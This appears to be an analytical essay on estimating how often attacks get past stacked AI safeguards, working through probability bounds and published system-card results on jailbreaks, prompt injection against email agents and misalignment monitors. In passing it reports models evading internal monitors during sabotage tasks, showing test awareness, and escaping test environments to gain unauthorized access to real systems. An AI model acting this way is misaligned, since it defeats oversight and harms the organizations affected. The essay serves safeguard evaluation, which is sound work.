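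A simplified version treats the two miss rates as known. If c is the assessor's confidence that the layers are no worse than independent, the expected joint miss rate is at most

**c·p₁·p₂ + (1 − c) × the smaller of p₁ and p₂**

The second term allows for complete overlap. With two layers that each miss 1%, even 90% confidence gives 0.109%, about eleven times the product, and nearly all of that comes from the remaining 10% doubt. End-to-end tests that find no misses shrink this term quickly. The last column again uses the worst case, placing the doubt at whichever miss rate gives the highest expected value after the tests.

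| Confidence that the layers are no worse than independent | Highest expected rate before testing | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.505% | 0.038% |
| 90% | 0.109% | 0.014% |
| 99% | 0.020% | 0.010% |

This suits a safeguard stack better than plain multiplication because the evaluator has to state their doubt as a number, which other people can challenge. Given Yang's results, for example, 90% confidence would be hard to defend for two language-model judges, but easier to defend for a judge combined with hand-written rules, provided attackers don't know the rules.

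### A layer that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is justified without assuming that failures are independent. Their paper, *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems…*, considers a complicated channel A and a channel B that is simple enough that it could have no faults. For example, engineers might have a mathematical proof that B's program is correct. They estimate A's failure rate and the probability that B is imperfect.

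The system can fail only if B is imperfect, and at worst it then fails on every demand that defeats A. The probability that the system fails on a random demand is therefore at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. If A fails on 1% of demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, this upper bound is 0.01%.

Multiplying the two numbers works because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on how difficult the demand is. An assessor who already knows A's failure rate can't predict A's next failure any better by learning that B has a fault. Doubts about the two numbers can still be related, for instance if the same specification mistake would affect both channels, and the assessor has to allow for that separately.

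The 0.01% figure averages a 99% chance that the system never fails with a 1% chance that it fails on up to 1% of demands. In the second case, a developer may see failures at 100 times that average rate.

This argument hardly fits a learned classifier, which is practically certain to have faults, so the bound is just the other layer's miss rate. A simple mechanical restriction is more likely to be free of faults. An example is a computer with no network connection, meant to stop an AI agent from sending files over the internet. That restriction can be perfect only for that one kind of harm, and the evaluator must check that nobody can switch it off.

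### Whether the prior does the work

Critics of Bayesian methods can fairly say that much of the saving comes from the prior. In the three-rate example, the evaluator becomes 95% sure of the 0.01% rate after about 3,270 clean tests, compared with 29,956 for the zero-failure bound. But the evaluator assumed from the start that the rate could only be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Adding 0.02% as a fourth, equally likely possibility raises the requirement to about 29,400 tests. Nearly all of the saving came from excluding rates just above the target without evidence.

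The estimate depends on how likely the evaluator considers each rate before testing, as well as on which rates are listed. Suppose one evaluator gives the three original rates probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, while a sceptic gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. After the same 1,000 clean tests, the first expects a bypass rate of 0.014% and the second 0.079%. Their estimates agree closely after 10,000 clean tests, but that many tests would support an upper bound of 0.03% without either evaluator's probabilities.

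Supporters reply that every method relies on assumptions and that a prior at least makes them explicit. Littlewood and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with every prior that seems plausible and using the most pessimistic one if there is no good reason to choose between them. Littlewood and Povyakalo's method applies the same idea more systematically. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

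Pessimistic assumptions can make the estimate too high, though. Littlewood and colleagues tried a shortcut in which the assessor gives only an upper limit for each channel's failure rate and treats that limit as the true rate. In one of their examples, with 4,000 demands and a single joint failure, the median estimate of the whole system's failure rate was 0.01% with the full prior, 0.033% when the channel records were ignored, and 0.123% with the shortcut. The shortcut was conservative in that example, but more so than ignoring the channel records, and the researchers could not prove that it would be conservative in every case.

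## What published safeguard evaluations can and cannot support

People outside a company usually have to judge its safeguards from what the company publishes. The published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, include tests of single layers, tests of assembled systems, and verdicts without numbers. When a result includes the number of attempts, the bound it supports can be much looser than readers would infer from that number.

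### Refusal rates for the model alone

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model, tested without its production safeguards, refused jailbreak prompts. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. OpenAI states that the test measures only one layer.

| Category | Prompts Astra failed to refuse | 95% interval |
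|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 2.7% | 1.3–4.4% |
| Biology, severe | 1.8% | 0.5–3.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 5.3% | 3.2–7.5% |
| Violence, severe | 1.7% | 0.5–3.1% |
| Cyber | 8.5% | 5.6–11.6% |

The interval widths suggest about 400 prompts per category. The first section treated 8.5% as the stack's highest possible bypass rate on the cyber prompts. Allowing for sampling error raises that maximum to 11.6%.

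In a separate check on cyber tasks, OpenAI's system safeguards blocked 85% of high-risk activity, which leaves 15%. OpenAI doesn't multiply this 15% by the 8.5% to get 1.3%, and others shouldn't either, because the two rates describe different populations. The 8.5% comes from prompts written to defeat the model, while the 15% comes from a set of tasks about defensive security work.

OpenAI's one claim about dependence between layers is that it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible precaution and gives reason to hope for a low correlation, but it doesn't measure the correlation. Eckhardt and Lee showed that developing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Recording both layers' verdicts on the same few thousand prompts would show how well the separation worked.

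In OpenAI's misuse monitor, several fast classifiers check for biological or cyber content. If any of them flags a message, a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. The monitor counts as one layer, like the cascade in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, so OpenAI is right to evaluate the two tiers together.

### Clean runs and their units

The clearest counts in the system card concern "dots", OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra and read a user's email. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could make a dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. In one test, each of 100 simulated inboxes received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. In another, an automated attacker repeatedly refined a single email using the dot's responses, and OpenAI ran 100 such chains of attempts. No attack in either test was scored as successful.

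OpenAI gives no bounds for these results. Those below come from applying the zero-failure formula to its counts.

| Test | Unit | Clean trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inboxes | Attack email | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| Full inboxes | Inbox | 100 | 3.0% |
| Refined emails | Attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Refined emails | Chain | 100 | 3.0% |

The bound of 0.018% is valid only if the 166 attacks in an inbox are independent, which is doubtful. A dot that has just flagged several suspicious emails may be more likely to flag the next one. With a correlation of 0.1 within each inbox, the 16,600 emails are equivalent to about 950 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.32%. A third of the emails were also attacks, so the dots had far more warning than in an ordinary inbox. The second test avoids this problem by hiding earlier attack emails from the dot. But each attempt in a chain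 builds on the last, so the safer claim is that this attacker succeeds in at most 3% of chains.

OpenAI doesn't state whether its automated production checks were running in either test, so the bounds may apply to the model and its instructions rather than the full stack.

Human testers had more success than the automated attacker against the same product. They found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the instructions and retested selected scenarios, but acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain. It considers the release appropriate because the attacks needed considerable setup and were often hard to reproduce. That may well be reasonable. But the bound from 16,600 emails without a successful attack covers only the automated attacker, so it doesn't rule out these known vulnerabilities.

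In a much larger test, OpenAI replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, and had a monitor flag misaligned behaviour. The monitor raised 42 flags at level 3, the second-highest severity, and none at level 4. This result supports an upper bound of 0.006% on the rate of level-4 flags, but a bound on the rate of level-4 behaviour also depends on how much of it the monitor catches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

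The replay may also differ from real use. GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 4.76% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI repeated its comparison with the previous model using only tasks without such signs, the reduction in flags was about 37%, close to the original 36%. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, although a model could notice a test without mentioning it.

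Some evaluations use too few test cases to support a strong claim, whatever the result. OpenAI used 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories to test the automatic reviewer that checks a dot's riskier commands. Even if the reviewer had caught all 30 in a category, its miss rate there could still be 9.5%.

### Assembled systems that sometimes fail

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, tested Astra in a configuration with safeguards. The system allowed 95.3% of harmless requests and refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The remaining 17.1% is an upper limit on the bypass rate for those requests, because some of the answers may be useless to an attacker. SecureBio had noted in its assessment of the previous model that such answers vary in risk.

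This limit is several times higher than the 2.7% and 1.8% that got past the model alone in OpenAI's own biology tests. The figures differ because the tests used different requests and drew the line between what the system should refuse and allow in different places, not because adding safeguards made the system weaker. Multiplying the 2.7% by the miss rates of further layers would have predicted a rate far below SecureBio's result.

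Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, tested Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 prompt injections. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% given above for cyber jailbreaks is a different measure, a rate per prompt for the model alone. In the benchmark quoted earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% after 15 attempts, so a model's rate can vary with the attack set even when the number of attempts is the same. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is still good evidence of improvement because both models faced the same attacks.

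Estimates that multiply per-layer results usually lack the rate at which one layer misses attacks that got past another, but one published pair of percentages lets us calculate it. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of tool use, the model prevented 96% of prompt injections, and the model with additional safeguards prevented 99.4%. The added safeguards therefore missed 15% of the attacks that got past the model (0.6 of every 4). This is more informative than a miss rate on attacks in general, but its margin of error can't be calculated without the number of attempts. For example, the overall attack success rate of 0.6% would have an upper bound of 1.2% if it came from 6 successes in 1,000 attempts, but 0.74% if it came from 60 in 10,000.

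### Verdicts and hours without counts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's cyber safeguards as "comparably robust" to those on Claude Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Both statements concern the assembled safeguards, which is what readers need to know about. But "comparably" could cover a twofold or tenfold difference, and "no evidence" could follow from ten attempts or ten million. To calculate a bound, readers would need to know the number of separate attacks or campaigns, who carried them out, and how many less severe jailbreaks they found.

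Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. The older model may still answer a rerouted request, so an end-to-end test has to grade those answers too when counting bypasses, rather than treat every detected request as blocked.

OpenAI describes its attackers in more detail. Four private organizations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on, and could see which stage of the stack had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much prohibited behaviour the jailbreak unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. OpenAI doesn't give the number of testers, hours or attempts. If each organization's whole engagement counts as one trial, four trials without a successful jailbreak show only that a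 team of this kind succeeds less than 53% of the time. The evidence is stronger than that bound implies, since skilled teams try many separate ideas, but calculating a tighter bound requires knowing how many they tried.

OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Part of this search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. That is a serious effort, but it can't be converted into a number of tests without knowing how long each attempt ran and how closely the attempts were related.

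Hours of human testing are easier to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute reports how long its testers take to find a universal jailbreak, which had risen to several hours in the results described earlier. If the chance of finding one stays constant from hour to hour, a single search that succeeded after six hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of only two. At the same confidence level, 1,000 hours without success would show that such testers need at least 334 hours on average. Both figures are rough because real searches speed up as testers learn, but they show why a report should include every search and its length as well as the typical time.

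### Bug bounties and production monitoring

A bug bounty pays outsiders for working attacks. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI offered selected researchers a bounty for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. Bounties bring in attackers with new ideas and can continue after release, when the stack is final. One valid report refutes a claim that no attack gets through.

A lack of reports is harder to interpret. Most participants may have given up after an hour, and someone who finds a valuable attack may keep it secret. The organizer can partly fix this by asking participants to register and log their time. If 60 people each spend at least 40 hours and none succeeds, the chance that a similar person succeeds in 40 hours is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence, provided that they worked separately and reported honestly.

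Production monitoring covers real attackers, but neither number needed to calculate a bypass rate is known. The count of successful bypasses leaves out those nobody noticed, and the count of harmful attempts would have to include those disguised well enough to look harmless. If the monitor is also one of the safeguards, its records can't show how many attacks it missed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* shows how long a serious event can go unnoticed. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own past transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic had recorded no such cases before the review. These were containment failures during tests, not jailbreaks by users, but a recorded count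 of zero jailbreaks can also leave out cases that nobody has noticed.

Reading a random sample of conversations shows how common bypasses are without relying on the monitor. If reviewers read 30,000 conversations and find no bypass, they can be about 95% confident that at most 0.01% of all conversations contain one. In a service with 10 million conversations a month, that could still be 1,000 conversations. The sample also reveals little about the share of harmful attempts that succeed, because it may contain hardly any attempts.

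Two sources of bypass reports can give a rough estimate of how many bypasses neither one found. Suppose a monitor finds 20 bypasses in a month, outsiders report 10, and 5 are on both lists. The monitor caught half of the outsiders' cases, so if it catches half of all bypasses, the total is about 40, and both sources missed about 15. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the two sources find bypasses independently, the same assumption that makes multiplying per-layer miss rates unreliable. If subtle bypasses tend to escape both sources, the true total is higher than 40.

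### When an earlier result lapses

A result applies to the configuration that produced it, but some results still hold after a change. If a filter can only pass or block an attempt, making it stricter blocks everything it blocked before and possibly more, so an earlier upper bound on attack success still holds for the same attacks. The bound no longer applies if the filter is loosened. Reordering such filters doesn't change whether a fixed attempt gets through, but moving a layer that rewrites text can change every later verdict, so the evaluator should test the stack again.

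Anthropic says the safety margin on Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards is temporarily wide while it works to reduce false alarms. A bypass rate measured with the wide margin will no longer apply once Anthropic narrows it. If the evaluators kept each classifier's scores, they could work out which of the old attempts the new threshold would miss, then run those attempts through the rest of the stack.

A new model is a bigger change, even with the same safeguards around it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model comes with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. But in tests of agents without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The outer layers would then have to stop attempts that an earlier model would have refused. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers,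 which read the model's internal state, separately for each model, so a result for one model's classifiers doesn't carry over to the next model's. A more capable model may also need a lower target rate for bypasses, because each one can do more harm.

Policy changes alter what counts as a bypass. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, which its predecessor's safeguards blocked. An attempt that counted as a bypass in June could be permitted use in September. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's, partly because of the same kind of change. A fall in the trigger rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a classifier has become more precise, more lenient or worse.

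The same model can also have several safeguard stacks at once. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits under OpenAI's standard safeguards, but 92% for vetted defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions doesn't run on one of its programming interfaces, and on another it can't automatically pause some requests. Evaluators should therefore report the access level and interface, as well as the model, with any bypass rate.

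A developer who changes one component can compare the old and new systems before deciding whether to run a full retest. When OpenAI moved Astra into the software that runs dots, it ran the same cyber tasks in both settings. The block rate for exploit development and red-teaming was 92% in each, while the rate for high-risk activity was 85% in the old setting and 87.5% in the new one. This comparison is useful for detecting a large fault, but the high-risk rates would fit a set of 40 tasks and, if so, differ by only one task. Rerunning known jailbreaks, which OpenAI also does, shows whether old faults have returned but not whether the change has created new ones.

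### The standards behind the verdicts

The developers base their release decisions on broader judgments than a bypass rate. OpenAI released Astra after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Shared ratings would make it easier to compare the severity of jailbreaks, but each rating describes only one jailbreak, so testers would still need to measure how often attackers succeed.

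Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four lines of evidence that each make it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining moderate evidence into a stronger conclusion is legitimate, but it resembles multiplying miss rates. How much stronger the conclusion can be depends on whether all four lines of evidence could mislead for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

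OpenAI's system card is a public summary of an internal report, and it leaves out details that could help attackers. That risk justifies keeping secret the techniques used and which layer failed. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the number of attempts, how they were grouped, and how many got through, because an attacker could do little with those figures and an outside evaluator can't calculate a bound without them.
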